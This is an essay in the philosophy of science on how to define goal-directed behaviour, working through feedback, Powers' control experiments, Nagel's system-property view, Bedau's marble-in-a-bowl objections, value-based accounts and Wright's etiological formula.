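With *k* = 0.5, each turn removes half of the error. With *k* = 2.2, the torpedo turns 88 degrees to correct a 40-degree error and ends up 48 degrees off on the other side. Negative numbers in the table mean the torpedo points to the left of the ship.

| *k* | Start | After 1 turn | After 2 turns | After 3 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
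| 1 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 40 | −20 | 10 | −5 |
| 2 | 40 | −40 | 40 | −40 |
| 2.2 | 40 | −48 | 57.6 | −69.1 |

After *n* turns the error is 40 × (1 − *k*)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero only if *k* lies between 0 and 2. Every turn in the table is in the right direction, but the bottom row goes wrong because the torpedo bases each turn on a measurement it made at the start of that turn. If it could measure and respond without delay, it would turn more and more slowly as the error shrank and never overshoot.

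Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that chases a moving light and fails in this way, swinging wider each time until it misses. They found the same pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain. Such a patient shows no obvious disturbance at rest, but when he tries to carry a glass of water from a table to his mouth, his hand swings back and forth, more widely as the glass gets closer, and the water spills. They suggested that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback in purposeful movement, though they supported this with an analogy and no measurements. Still, the feedback account explains how a person can have a purpose, constantly correct his movements toward it, and fail because of the corrections, which a definition based on success alone would miss.

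The trouble is that a marble can follow the same rule. Put one in a bowl of syrup so thick that the marble never gathers any momentum. Near the bottom of the bowl, the pull down the slope is proportional to the marble's distance *x* from the lowest point, and the syrup's resistance is proportional to its speed. The two balance, so the speed is proportional to the distance:

d*x*/d*t* = −*ax*

where *a* is larger for a steeper bowl or a thinner syrup. Over any interval of length *T*, the distance shrinks by the factor e^(−*aT*). This is the torpedo's rule again, with *k* = 1 − e^(−*aT*). If the marble covers half the remaining distance every second, then 40 mm becomes 20 mm and then 10 mm, just as 40 degrees became 20 and then 10.

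The marble's motion can't match every row of the table. In syrup this thick, *k* always lies between 0 and 1. In a thinner liquid the marble may roll past the lowest point, but each swing is smaller than the last because the marble loses energy to friction and can't replace it. Swings that grow from 40 to 48 to 57.6 need a source of power, so they can show that a system isn't a marble in a bowl. But a torpedo produces growing swings only when its steering is faulty. When it steers well, its errors shrink exactly as the marble's distances do, and we can't tell from the equation which system produced them.

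This problem received little attention in the early debate. Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, observed that both critics and defenders of the 1943 article had accepted the concept of feedback more or less intuitively. The critics mostly objected to the article's neglect of what goes on inside a system and to its use of the word "teleological".

### The car that follows a man

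The best-known criticism is the philosopher Richard Taylor's *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950). Taylor points out that, under the article's definition, a perfectly static object, such as a boulder in a stream, "behaves" if the things around it move. This objection does little to undermine the article, which already describes its definition of behaviour as too broad to be useful until later divisions narrow it, the first of which would exclude the boulder.

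Taylor's remark about "correlation" matters more, because the article's definition of a goal depends on the word and never explains it. As he notes, the word ordinarily means only that two things are in some mutual relation. In that sense, a landslide that comes to rest against a barn has reached a correlation with the barn. The word can also mean a constant relation, but Taylor's example of this is the hands of a clock, and the definition was meant to exclude clocks.

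He also doubted that anyone could pick out the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes. After a torpedo hits a ship and explodes, its fragments come to rest on the seabed. That is also a final condition in which the torpedo has a definite spatial relation to another object. Most people would call the hit the goal and the fragments on the seabed a side effect, but they may be relying on their knowledge of what navies want torpedoes for.

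*Philosophy of Science* printed Taylor's criticism and a reply in its October 1950 issue. In the reply, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complain that Taylor emphatically objects to nearly everything in the original article, including their claim that a system may reach a final condition at all. They then describe a car that follows a man along a road "with the clear purpose of running him down". In a passage quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, they ask what important difference it will make to our analysis of the car's behaviour whether a human being drives it or mechanical sense organs and controls guide it.

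The difference need not matter for predicting the car's path. If the man dodges left, the car turns left in both cases. The example supports the claim that one method of analysis can cover people and machines. But it takes the car's purpose as given, and the dispute was about how we identify that purpose. A driver who only wants to frighten the man and plans to brake at the last moment steers the same way until then.

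We could ask the driver what she wants, but we have to experiment to find out what the machine is following. Suppose the man throws his red coat over a hedge, and the car crashes through the hedge after it. We have then discovered, without consulting the car's builder, that it was following the coat. The same method distinguishes the torpedo's target from its resting place, because the torpedo changes course if the ship moves but not if the seabed is deeper. This largely answers the worry about tacit human purposes, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks that having a purpose requires wanting something. In a rejoinder, Taylor explained purpose in terms of desire and belief, and on that view the driver has a purpose and the mechanism doesn't, even if they steer in similar ways.

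### Finding out what a system controls

The control theorist William Powers developed this kind of experiment into a quantitative test. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, Powers (1978) argues that psychologists had misread Wiener's diagrams and looked for the goal in the wrong place. A control system acts to keep what it senses close to a *reference signal*, which specifies the value the sensed quantity should have. In a living thing, processes inside the organism set this signal, and he writes that another name for it is "purpose". The senses provide information only about the present state. This improves on the phrase "signals from the goal", which suggests that the goal has to be an object in the world that sends something back. A cat waiting at an empty mousehole has a goal, but there is no mouse there to send a signal.

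To test whether a system controls a variable, the experimenter disturbs the variable and calculates how much it would vary if the system's actions were unrelated to the disturbance. If it varies much less than that, something is stabilising it. The experimenter then has to check that the system senses the variable, by blocking the sensing and seeing whether the variable starts to drift.

In the experiments, a practised subject held a stick that moved a bar of light up and down a screen, while a computer added a random disturbance that the subject could not see. When the task was to keep the bar level with a row of dots, the bar strayed by about 2% of the full scale. The stick's position was almost a mirror image of the disturbance, with a correlation normally above 0.99. The correlation between the stick and the bar was usually below 0.1, even though the subject could detect the disturbance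 only by watching the bar.

Another experiment put four bars on the screen, each with its own disturbance. Pushing the stick moved two of them one way and two the other, and the subject chose which one to hold steady. For example, if the stick alone and the disturbance alone would each make a bar vary by 40 mm, and the two are unrelated, the bar should vary by √(40² + 40²) ≈ 57 mm, because the squares of the two variations add. If it actually varies by 6 mm, the stick must be cancelling most of the disturbance.

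Powers expressed the result as a stability factor, which is zero for a variable the subject doesn't control and negative for one the subject stabilises. For a controlled bar it was typically between −4 and −9. For the others it came close to zero in runs of ten minutes, though in short runs it could be between −1 and +1. When Powers covered the chosen bar with a strip of cardboard, the subject lost control of it, but covering the other bars made no difference.

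Subjects could also control something less obvious, such as the difference in height between two bars. The bars then wandered up and down together. An experimenter who tested each bar separately would conclude that the subject controlled nothing, so the test can only confirm a goal that somebody has thought of testing for. Within that limit it identifies goals well, but all the subjects were people who had agreed to control something, so these experiments don't show what result the test would give for a system that has no goal.

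Powers does not discuss marbles or other passive equilibria. His equations do not exclude them either, since he says that they apply to any relationship between a system and its environment that has the right general form, whether or not it involves a control system. The central quantity is the *loop gain*, which measures how strongly a change in the input comes back to the input by way of the system's own output. If the loop gain is *G*, then

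change in the input = effect of the disturbance ÷ (1 − *G*)

For his subjects, *G* was typically −30 or stronger, so a disturbance that would have moved the bar 31 mm by itself moved it about 1 mm.

He also worked out what happens if the system responds in steps. With *G* = −30, it reaches its steady state in one step if it makes 1/31 of the calculated change each time, and it oscillates forever if it makes 2/31. These are the cases *k* = 1 and *k* = 2 in the torpedo's table. So the mathematics of control, which describes people accurately, also describes the marble in syrup.

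The result of the test depends on what we count as the system and what we count as its surroundings, as the marble shows. Suppose that a steady sideways push moves the marble 1 cm up the side of the bowl, where it stops. On a flat table the same push would have sent it rolling away, so compared with the table, the bowl stabilises the marble. But if we include the slope of the bowl when we calculate how far the marble should move, it moves exactly as far as expected. We could treat a person in the same way, by including her muscles and nerves in the calculation, if we knew enough about them.

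The check for sensing is more useful. A strip of cardboard can block the subject's view of the bar of light without changing the arm, the stick or the disturbance. No similar step works for the marble in the bowl, because the slope both guides and moves it, and the guidance can be stopped only by removing the slope. Ernest Nagel had already looked for a similar separation in the independence of a system's parts.

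### Droplets with their own fuel

A chemical experiment is a hard case for both of the conditions that exclude the river. In *Maze Solving by Chemotactic Droplets* (Lagzi, Soh and colleagues, 2010), oil droplets crossed a maze by chemotaxis, which is movement along a chemical gradient, and took the shortest path toward a source of acid at one of the exits. The article calls the droplets "self-propelled".

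According to Adamatzky, the maze was about 16 mm square, with channels 1.4 mm wide, and held an alkaline solution of potassium hydroxide. The experimenters placed a block of gel soaked in hydrochloric acid at the exit. After about 40 seconds, the acid had spread enough to set up a gradient through the maze. They then put a one-microlitre droplet at the entrance. The droplet contained a fatty acid and either mineral oil or another liquid that does not mix with water. *The Chemotactic Droplet* (2010), a post on a chemistry blog, gives the droplet's speed as about 1 mm per second.

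The droplet moves because of differences in surface tension, the pull that makes a liquid's surface behave like a stretched skin. In alkaline liquid, the fatty acid that leaks out of the droplet loses a hydrogen ion, and in that form it lowers the surface tension. The liquid is more acidic closer to the exit, so less of the fatty acid is in that form and the surface tension is higher. Liquid at the surface flows toward the higher tension and carries the droplet with it.

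Suzuno, Ueyama and colleagues (2014), in *Maze Solving Using Fatty Acid Chemistry*, mixed the fatty acid into the liquid throughout the maze and put grains of dye at the entrance in place of the droplet. The acid at the exit now made the liquid flow without help from the dye. The flow was strongest along the shortest path, and the dye marked that path within about 10 seconds. After about a minute it had coloured the longer routes too, and some of it drifted into dead ends.

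The dye is clearly passive, like a leaf on a stream. The droplet is more plausibly active, because it releases the fatty acid that creates the flow carrying it. But it doesn't supply all of the energy, since the reaction also uses the alkali in the maze and the acid at the exit. If having its own supply of fatty acid makes the droplet active, then moving that supply into the surrounding liquid would be enough to make it passive, even if it followed the same route. This physical difference is real, but it would be odd if it determined whether something had a goal.

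Signals from the goal do reach the droplet, in the plain sense that acid spreads to it from the exit and affects its direction while it moves. If someone turned the droplet around or nudged it backwards, the difference in acidity would still draw it toward the exit. The droplet never measures how far it has to go, but neither does the light-chasing machine of 1943, whose path depends only on the direction and intensity of the light. Rosenblueth and colleagues also put the amoeba in the feedback class, although it merely follows a source. It is hard to see how they could include the amoeba on those grounds and exclude the droplet.

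Some scientists would welcome the droplet's inclusion. *Droplets As Liquid Robots* (2017) argues that droplets can count as robots with some of the characteristics of living systems, such as movement, self-division and group dynamics. None of these characteristics amounts to correcting an error.

A stricter reading of "signal" would exclude the droplet by requiring that what guides a system be separable from what drives it. The sound of the ship's propellers steers the torpedo, while a motor drives it. If an engineer swapped the wires from the two microphones, the torpedo would turn away from the ship with its motor running as strongly as before. The difference in acidity sets the droplet's direction by producing the pull that moves it, so there is no connection to swap. The separability requirement would be hard to add to the 1943 article's definition, because the article's method leaves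 out the internal structure that would show whether a system meets it.

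## The marble in a bowl and the attempts to exclude it

Separating what guides a system from what drives it requires looking at how its parts are connected. The theoretical biologist Gerd Sommerhoff did this in *Analytical Biology* (1950), and Ernest Nagel developed Sommerhoff's idea in *The Structure of Science* (1961) and again in 1977. According to Okasha, Nagel approved of Sommerhoff's aim of giving a single account of goals that covers human agents, living things without intentions and inanimate systems. A marble in a bowl always rolls back to the bottom, and it proved very hard to exclude from such an account.

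### Parts that offset one another

Sommerhoff's central idea is *directive correlation*. Suppose a pigeon swerves and the falcon chasing it swerves too. The pigeon's swerve, *c*, affects both where the pigeon will be a second later, *E*, and which way the falcon heads, *R*. Only some headings lead to a catch from any given position. If *M* is the set of pairs that do, the falcon's response is directively correlated with the pigeon's position when

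(*E*(*c*), *R*(*c*)) lies in *M* for every *c* within some range

The range rules out a single lucky catch, but the marble would still satisfy the formula. When a gust pushes it up the side of the bowl, the pull back toward the bottom always matches the distance it has moved. Sommerhoff therefore also required *E* and *R* to be independent, or "orthogonal", meaning that the laws of nature must allow any value of one to occur with any value of the other at the same moment. A falcon meets this condition because it can physically head in any direction, wherever the pigeon is.

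Nagel applied this idea to a system's parts. In Tugby's summary, a *primary variation* is a change in one part that would take the system out of its end state if the other parts stayed as they were. The system is goal-directed if, over some range of primary variations, the other parts change in ways that keep it in the end state or bring it back. Nagel also required the states of the parts to be independent. In *Goal-Directed Processes in Biology*, Nagel (1977) called this the "system-property" view because, on this view, whether a system has a goal depends on how its parts are organised.

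One of Nagel's clear cases is the water in a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90%. Five litres of blood would hold 4.5 litres of water. If another half litre of water entered and nothing else changed, the proportion would rise to 5.0/5.5, or 90.9%. If half a litre left, it would fall to 4.0/4.5, or 88.9%. In Nagel's simplified physiology, the kidneys prevent the rise by removing water from the blood, and the muscles prevent the fall by releasing water into it.

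Let *w* be the water that enters the blood each hour from drinking, minus what sweating takes out. Let *m* be what the muscles release and *k* what the kidneys remove. The amount of water stays the same when

*w* + *m* = *k*

In an invented example, 100 ml of water from drinking and 20 ml from the muscles balance the 120 ml that the kidneys remove. If the amount from drinking, *w*, rises to 300 ml, the balance can return when the muscles release only 10 ml and the kidneys remove 310 ml. No law of nature makes the amounts added and removed equal, and failing kidneys may go on removing 120 ml while water builds up.

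### The engine and its governor

Nagel's other clear case is a steam engine with a Watt governor. Weinberger describes how it works in *Homeostasis and Causal Control* (2025). The engine turns a vertical spindle that carries two hinged arms, each with a heavy ball at the end. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward and partly close the steam valve. When somebody connects another loom and the engine slows, the balls drop and the valve opens.

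If the governor is not connected to the engine, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the governor's arms. Nagel took this to show that speed and arm spread are independent in the sense he needed. The machine makes one depend on the other, and no known law of nature would do so without the machine.

Weinberger shows that the governor doesn't hold the speed constant, although Nagel says the system has a certain speed as its goal. In the standard equations, the steady speed varies inversely with the square root of the workload, so 10% more load lowers it by nearly 5%. The governor couldn't adjust the steam to the load if the speed stayed constant, because the speed sets the spread of the arms and the arms control how much steam enters. The engine would get the same steam however many looms were running.

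What the governor does match exactly is the steam and the load. If *P*₁ is the turning force from the steam, *P* is the opposing force from the load, *ω* is the speed and *I* measures how hard the machinery is to speed up or slow down, then

*I* d*ω*/d*t* = *P*₁ − *P*

The speed is steady only when *P*₁ equals *P*. Nagel can keep his example by defining the goal as a range of speeds. But an observer who didn't know what mill owners wanted might reasonably say that the goal was to match the steam to the load, since the machine does that better than it keeps a steady speed.

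### Why the marble matters

An *equilibrium system* is one that tends toward a steady state. Examples include a mammal's blood, a marble in a bowl and a damped pendulum. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Mark Bedau calls the task of finding a condition that excludes equilibrium systems without goals but keeps those with goals the *equilibrium problem*.

Bedau also lists a frictionless pendulum, whose equilibrium is a regular swing, but this is a poor example because a push permanently widens the swing. A pendulum clock does return to its old swing, because its mechanism replaces or holds back energy, but somebody built it to do that. The marble and the damped pendulum return to equilibrium without such a mechanism, and they are enough to raise the problem.

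Nagel admitted that plasticity and persistence, without a further condition, "would apply to well nigh all processes" and that the concept of goal-directedness would then be superfluous. The cyberneticist Ross Ashby was thinking about the same problem. The index to his journal lists, under *Directive correlation*, an entry on "Getting from simple equilibrium to directive correlation".

Bedau argues that accepting that marbles have goals would not save the definition, because it also gives the wrong answer for faulty systems. Suppose a thermostat is set to 20°C, but a fault makes it hold the room at 12°C. It reaches 12°C plastically and persistently, so the definition counts 12°C as its goal and leaves out the fault.

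Another attempt to exclude the marble says that an equilibrium system has a goal only if people take an interest in where it ends up. But then nothing would have had goals before there were people, and an undiscovered animal would have none today. Interest also doesn't seem to be enough, since someone can care whether a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl without giving it a goal. These objections give the defender good reason to look instead at how the system works. Bedau examines six conditions that might exclude the marble, some of which are different readings of Nagel's requirement of independence.

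### Adding variables and forces

A pendulum's workings are easy to write down. For small swings, if the bob has mass *m*, hangs from a string of length *L* and is a distance *x* to one side, the force on it is

*F* = −(*mg*/*L*)*x*

where *g* is the strength of gravity and the minus sign means that the force points back toward the middle. A bob 10 cm to one side on a one-metre string feels a pull equal to a tenth of its weight.

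Nagel's requirement might mean only that at least two independent variables govern the system. Bedau answers with a pendulum that hangs from a rubber band. Temperature changes the band's length, and therefore the force that pulls a displaced bob back. Temperature and gravity are independent, so this pendulum meets the requirement. A pendulum that hangs from a balloon also meets it, because gravity weakens as the balloon rises, by about 0.3% at 10 km. So do ordinary pendulums, since air resistance and wear affect them, and so does a marble in a bowl that floats on a pond.

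These examples defeat the condition, because a change in temperature has nothing to do with bringing the bob back. The condition may not exclude the plain marble either. The laws of motion allow a marble to have any speed at any position in the bowl, so its position and speed are two independent variables. Bedau grants that the marble fails the condition, presumably because he counts only the variables that determine the forces on it. A defender of the condition should require independent parts instead of independent variables, since a marble's speed is not a part.

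Perhaps the system must instead have at least two independent *restoring* forces, as the blood has its kidneys and muscles. The rubber band and the balloon then fail, because gravity alone pulls their bobs back. But if the bob is steel and a magnet sits beneath it, the magnet adds a second pull:

*F* = −(*mg*/*L* + *b*)*x*

where *b* depends on the strength of the magnet. Nobody gives a pendulum a goal by adding a magnet, so the condition still admits too much. It probably excludes too much as well. A governor controls only the steam, and many thermostats control only a boiler, with the cold outside doing the rest.

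Gravity and the magnet pull in the same direction without affecting each other, so one way to exclude the marble is to require that the restoring forces be coordinated. Bedau objects that the kidneys and muscles are not coordinated either, because each responds only to the water in the blood. His objection depends partly on simplified physiology, since in a real body the brain responds to concentrated blood by releasing a hormone that makes the kidneys save water and by making the animal thirsty. But an animal whose kidneys and muscles worked separately would still regulate the water in its blood, so coordination can't be necessary for goal-directedness. The definition also becomes circular if "coordinated" means working together for the sake of an end. Bedau adds that some complex equilibrium systems meet the coordination requirement without having goals, but he leaves the examples to another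 essay.

### Disturbance, restoration and a broken bowl

The required independence might be between what disturbs the system and what restores it. A pendulum fails this test because, once gravity and the string are given, its displacement *x* alone fixes the restoring force *F* at each moment. That dependence is all Nagel needs. Bedau expresses it by saying that the disturbing and restoring forces on a pendulum are equal and opposite at each moment. Taken literally, this would leave the bob hanging to one side, with no net force to bring it back.

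Bedau objects that the condition also excludes most real goal-directed systems, a point that goes back to the philosopher Andrew Woodfield. Persistence means that restoring forces end up balancing disturbing ones. If a system guarantees that balance, the two kinds of force aren't independent.

Nagel could have answered by pointing to the words "at the same moment" in his requirement. When another loom is connected to the engine, the valve is at first set for the old load, so the steam doesn't match the load until later. Weinberger's model of the governor reflects this. Over a short time, one has to specify the starting speed and the starting angle of the arms separately, but once the system has settled, the load determines both. So the governor can have independent parts at each moment and still eventually restore the balance.

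This condition counts the governor as goal-directed, but it also counts water. When someone raises the east rim of the hollow described earlier, the water takes hours to reach the west rim. The change in the rim and the rise of the water are as separate in time as the change in load and the movement of the valve, so a delay doesn't make a system goal-directed.

Nagel's own answer to Woodfield was that the disturbing and restoring variables need only be independent when we ignore any balance that the system itself brings about. In the governor, the connection between speed and steam depends on how the machine is assembled. If it were taken apart, the laws of nature would no longer make one vary with the other.

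Bedau replies that if the bowl shatters, no restoring force balances a push on the marble. The balance in the intact bowl therefore also depends on the structure of the system, so by Nagel's test, the marble and its bowl should have a goal.

A defender could object that the engine and the bowl aren't alike. An engine without its governor still runs at some speed, and the loose arms can still have any spread, so both variables exist and vary freely. But a smashed bowl has no pull toward its centre, and if one of the two variables has disappeared, it is hard to say they have become independent.

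But Bedau could swap the bowl for another without breaking anything. Three centimetres from the centre, the sideways pull on the marble is zero on a flat plate, half its weight on a slope of 30 degrees, and more on a steeper slope. The laws of nature alone allow any of these pulls at that position. Only the shape of the bowl ties position to pull, just as only the linkage ties speed to steam. So Bedau is right that Nagel's test admits the marble, and appealing to the difference between laws and structures won't exclude it.

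However, the marble and the engine differ in another way. The engine's valve opens when the engine slows, but the bowl stays the same when the marble moves, and the slope at a given point changes only if a person swaps the bowls. Nagel's theory already requires *other parts* to change to make up for a primary variation, which does not happen in the bowl. His test for independence fails, but this part of his theory does not depend on it.

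### The pendulum over the waterfall's magnet

The last condition, from the philosopher Robert Van Gulick, is that the causal connection between disturbance and restoration must not be simple and direct. Bedau's counterexample is a pendulum with a steel bob on a rubber band, under a balloon and over an electromagnet. He hangs it from the bob of another pendulum and puts everything in a chamber without gravity. A distant waterfall powers the magnet, and the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge sets the temperature of the chamber, and so the length of the rubber band. He says the connection is now very complicated, but the pendulum still has no goal.

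Most of the machine's complication is outside the causal chain that leads from the disturbance to the restoration. Traffic changes how strongly the bob returns, but it isn't part of that chain because the bob's movement doesn't change the traffic. The chain is still short: the bob moves to one side, and the magnet pulls it back. To make it longer, Bedau would have to add something like a light sensor that detects the bob and turns up the magnet when the bob strays. Many people would then call the device a controller and say that it had a goal, so this example doesn't refute the condition.

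A different weakness of the condition is that nobody has said how complicated the chain must be. The chain in the governor is short too: the spindle slows, the balls drop and the valve opens. A rule strict enough to exclude every pendulum might also exclude the governor, which Nagel treated as a clear case of goal-directedness.

Bedau tests the conditions separately, but a defender might require several together, which would exclude everything that any one of them excludes. For example, the marble passes the condition about structure, but it would fail a requirement for two restoring forces because gravity is its only one. However, the combination would also exclude everything that any one condition wrongly excludes. Requiring coordination would exclude the simplified kidneys and muscles, and requiring two controlled restoring forces would exclude the governor.

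Tugby suggests combining independence with negative feedback, since he finds it hard to think of a feedback system whose controlling variables are not independent. He thinks marbles and pendulums clearly lack feedback. But Weinberger counts even a simple pendulum as having negative feedback that keeps it stable, because its position affects its later motion. Both are right, since they mean different things by "feedback". The combination excludes marbles and pendulums only if feedback means a loop through a separate part, and it is mostly this requirement that excludes them.

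### What a defender can keep

The strongest version of Nagel's view that comes out of these attempts keeps his primary variations and makes the role of the other parts explicit. A system has an end state as a goal if it reaches or keeps that state plastically and persistently, and in addition:

1. when a disturbance changes one part of the system, a different part changes in response;
2. if the responding part stayed as it was, the system would not recover;
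3. somebody could disconnect the two parts and leave each of them able to vary as before.

This list keeps several of Bedau's conditions in a reduced form. It applies the independence of variables to parts, and it still requires an indirect connection, but one step through another part is enough. An experimenter can also apply the list by clamping the responding part and seeing what happens.

| System | What the disturbance changes | What responds | With the response blocked |
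|---|---|---|---|
| Engine with governor | speed | arms and steam valve | the engine keeps slowing |
| Blood | share of water | kidneys and muscles | the share stays wrong |
| Marble in a bowl | position of the marble | no other part | nothing to block |
| Pendulum with a magnet | position of the bob | no other part | nothing to block |
| Pendulum hung from another | position of the lower bob | the upper bob moves too | the lower bob still returns |

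The pendulum hung from another pendulum shows why the list needs its second condition. The lower bob pulls the upper one aside, and the two can have any combination of angles. But if someone clamps the upper bob, the lower one still swings back to rest, so the upper bob's movement isn't what brings it back.

A bathtub is a harder case. With the tap running and the drain open, the water rises until the pressure pushes it out as fast as it comes in. Weinberger compares the causal diagrams of the tub and the governor because they have the same shape. The depth of the water affects the outflow as the speed of the engine affects the steam. But the governor has a valve that can be held in place. In the tub, as in the hollow, the same water rises and flows out, and the only way to hold the outflow constant while the depth varies is to replace the open drain with something like a pump. This difference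 is real, but it depends on counting the valve, and not the water near the drain, as a part. A complete theory would need a rule for dividing systems into parts that doesn't appeal to what the parts are for.

Some natural systems also seem to meet all three conditions. Volcanoes release carbon dioxide, which warms the earth. Rain carries some of the gas out of the air, and chemical reactions with rock eventually lock it up in limestone on the seabed. These reactions go faster in a warmer, wetter climate, so warming increases the removal of carbon dioxide, which cools the earth again over hundreds of thousands of years. If the rate of removal couldn't change, the planet would stay warm. Ice over the rock can break the connection while the volcanoes keep releasing gas. Most people would still hesitate to say that the earth has the goal of a steady temperature, though Tugby, given his remark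 about the rock cycle, may be less reluctant.

So the repaired view excludes the marble, but only by relying on a disputed rule about parts, and it still includes things that many people think have no goals. Okasha goes further and holds that no version of the systems view has managed to exclude the marble, pick out one goal for each process and allow for goals that a system never reaches. The repaired view makes some progress on the first of these requirements but does not help with the other two.

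Nagel was less certain of the boundary than his examples suggest. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited*, notes that Nagel's independence is relative to the *known* laws of nature, and that Nagel accepted this as an honest admission about the state of science. Oddly, this means the discovery of a new law could take away a system's goal without changing the system. Defining independence by the actual laws, known or not, avoids this problem, but then nobody could be sure that a system had a goal until physics was complete.

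In a 1961 passage that Suppes quotes, Nagel recalled that people once regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed because they believed that each thing had a natural place. He left open whether the present distinction between systems with and without goals always has an objective basis. Bedau thinks the distinction is based on whether a system's behaviour is good for anything, which no study of the system's workings could reveal.

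## A balance organ, a vortex and a living cell: value, history and self-maintenance

To test whether goal-directedness depends on benefit, Bedau imagines an animal whose balance organ is a marble in a bowl. The animal stays upright as long as it keeps the marble at the bottom, and the marble's rolling benefits the animal by giving it a sense of balance. He also imagines people who measure how stable a surface is by putting a bowl on it and watching the marble. In both cases, he argues, the marble acquires a function and becomes at least part of a goal-directed system, although it obeys the same physics as a marble in a kitchen bowl. He concludes that benefit is at least part of what ordinary marbles and pendulums lack.

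The marble has also joined a more complicated system, but Bedau argues that complexity alone doesn't produce a goal. In his example, a solar system full of planets, moons and comets could contain a simple equilibrium system without either system having a goal.

This answer shows that complexity alone is not enough, but the animal example adds a feedback loop as well as a benefit. The organ is useful only if nerves detect where the marble is and muscles shift the body when it rolls. A platform on motorised legs that levels itself by tracking a marble in a bowl would have the loop without the benefit if its builder had left it running in a shed and died, and nobody would ever use it. If a brick fell under one leg, the platform would straighten up, and many people would say that it still has the goal of staying level. Benefit without a loop seems to bring a function but no goal, as with a tooth,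 which benefits an animal by grinding its food but isn't pursuing anything.

### Why water is good for a plant but not for a vortex

By Bedau's definition, X is good for Y only if Y has interests of its own, these interests do not depend on the value that anyone else places on Y, and X promotes them or forms part of them. Water is good for a plant, whether or not the plant wants it, because the plant can do well or badly regardless of what the gardener thinks of it. Rain is not good for a river in this sense, because the river needs rain to keep flowing but has no interests of its own.

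The vortex over a bathtub drain also needs a steady supply of water to exist. But he denies that the water is good for the vortex, because the vortex has no interests. Keeping something in existence is therefore not the same as benefiting it. He thinks that people, other animals and even plants have interests, while sticks, stones and specks of dust do not. He admits that explaining why would take a theory of value, and he relies instead on how widely people share this view. The account therefore lacks support where it most needs it, because the things he credits with interests are largely the living things that people already credit with goals.

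The gap may also make the account circular. Some philosophers hold that what is good for a thing is whatever helps it achieve its natural end. If ends also depend on what is good, neither idea explains the other. Bedau replies that there are other theories of value, and that even a circular pair of theories could be informative, since people can understand purposes without noticing that value is involved. That may be so, but it won't satisfy anyone who hoped to explain goals in simpler terms.

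He has a better answer to the worry that values exist only in the minds of observers. His theory needs only facts about what makes an organism better or worse off, not moral values, and a botanist can investigate such facts by examining whether a plant is healthy.

### The smoker and the useful river

A man who crosses town to buy cigarettes is pursuing a goal that is bad for him. If every goal had to benefit its owner, he would have no goal. Bedau claims only that value "typically" plays a central role in goal-directed systems, so one could reply that the man uses the same memory, planning and legs to buy food, and that these usually do him good. This reply explains why he is the kind of being that has goals, but not why cigarettes are his goal on this trip. One could add that the cigarettes only have to seem good to him. That works for people, but it can't explain why a moth flies into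 a candle unless things can seem good to moths.

A river can also benefit a town by turning its mill and supplying its drinking water. Bedau grants that it is easy to imagine water running downhill to somebody's advantage, but says value doesn't have to play any part in such systems. His best reply is that the benefit must help to explain the behaviour. The river would run the same way if everyone left the town. But if the townspeople dig a canal to bring water to their houses, the benefit does help to explain why water flows there, and most people would agree that the canal has a purpose.

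The value account treats a thermostat as goal-directed because it benefits the people in the house, just as Bedau thinks an engine governor benefits the people who use the engine. It also gives the right goal for a faulty thermostat that reliably returns a room to 12°C instead of 20°C. The goal is still 20°C, because that is the temperature that benefits the household.

The torpedo is a harder case, because it destroys itself and any benefit goes to the navy that fired it. Suppose the war ended an hour ago and a hit would now help nobody. The torpedo still steers as it did before, so it would be strange if the end of the war had removed its goal. A defender can reply that the torpedo keeps its goal because its makers expected a benefit when they built it. But then the goal depends on why the torpedo exists, and the benefit itself may be unnecessary.

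### Behaviour that occurs because of what it tends to do

In the 1970s the American philosopher Larry Wright proposed a formula that leaves benefit out. A system does *B* for the sake of *G* if and only if

1. *B* tends to bring about *G*, and
2. *B* occurs because it tends to bring about *G*.

Wright explained the parts of things in a similar way. *Organisms as Agents* (Nahas, 2025) quotes Wright's example of a watch, which has a second hand because the hand makes seconds easier to read. The formula also separates ends from side effects. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts.

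A river runs downhill because of gravity and the slope beneath it. Running downhill tends to bring the water to the sea, but that isn't why it runs downhill, since it would run just as readily into a closed basin.

A trained rat, by contrast, turns left in a maze because left turns have tended to lead to food. It first turned left by chance and found food, and over the next twenty runs it turned left more and more often. This is the law of effect that troubled McDougall's colleagues. It involves no backward causes, as the formula shows, because the food that explains today's turn came from earlier runs. Natural selection works the same way over generations. Falcons that turned with their prey caught more of it and left more young, so today's falcons turn because such turns tend to end in a catch. The word "tend" allows any particular chase to fail.

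The torpedo satisfies the formula through its engineers, who connected the microphones to the rudder because turning toward the noise tends to bring a torpedo to a ship. The engineers had their own goals, but Wright can apply the same formula to them. A working thermostat qualifies for the same reason. A thermostat stuck at 12°C does not have 12°C as its goal, since its tendency to hold the room at that temperature is not why anyone installed it.

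But rivers also have histories, which creates a problem for the formula. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, compare a habit to a riverbed. Flowing water deepens the bed, and the deeper bed channels the flow. Suppose a river splits into two channels across a plain. The one with slightly more water deepens faster and eventually takes the whole flow. Running down that channel tends to deepen it, and the water runs there today partly because earlier flow deepened it. Taken literally, the formula implies that the river runs there for the sake of deepening its bed.

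A defender could insist that the history must involve learning, natural selection or design. This excludes the river, since river channels don't learn or reproduce. But it replaces the formula with a list, and the defender then has to explain what the items have in common without saying that they all produce things with goals, which would be circular.

### A falcon with no past

Suppose lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, rearranges the matter there into an exact duplicate of a living falcon. The philosopher Donald Davidson told a similar story in 1987 about a duplicate of himself. The new falcon flies after a pigeon and turns whenever the pigeon turns. It has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so neither selection nor learning explains what it does. If Wright's formula requires a history of selection or learning, the duplicate has no goal, even though an ordinary falcon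 making the same movements has the goal of catching the pigeon.

Some philosophers accept this result. Ruth Millikan, who bases purposes on evolutionary history, held that an accidental double of a person would have no beliefs or intentions. Other categories also depend on history. For example, a perfect copy of a banknote is not money if the right bank did not issue it. Defenders add that no accidental double will ever appear, and that a theory of real animals need not fit people's intuitions about one.

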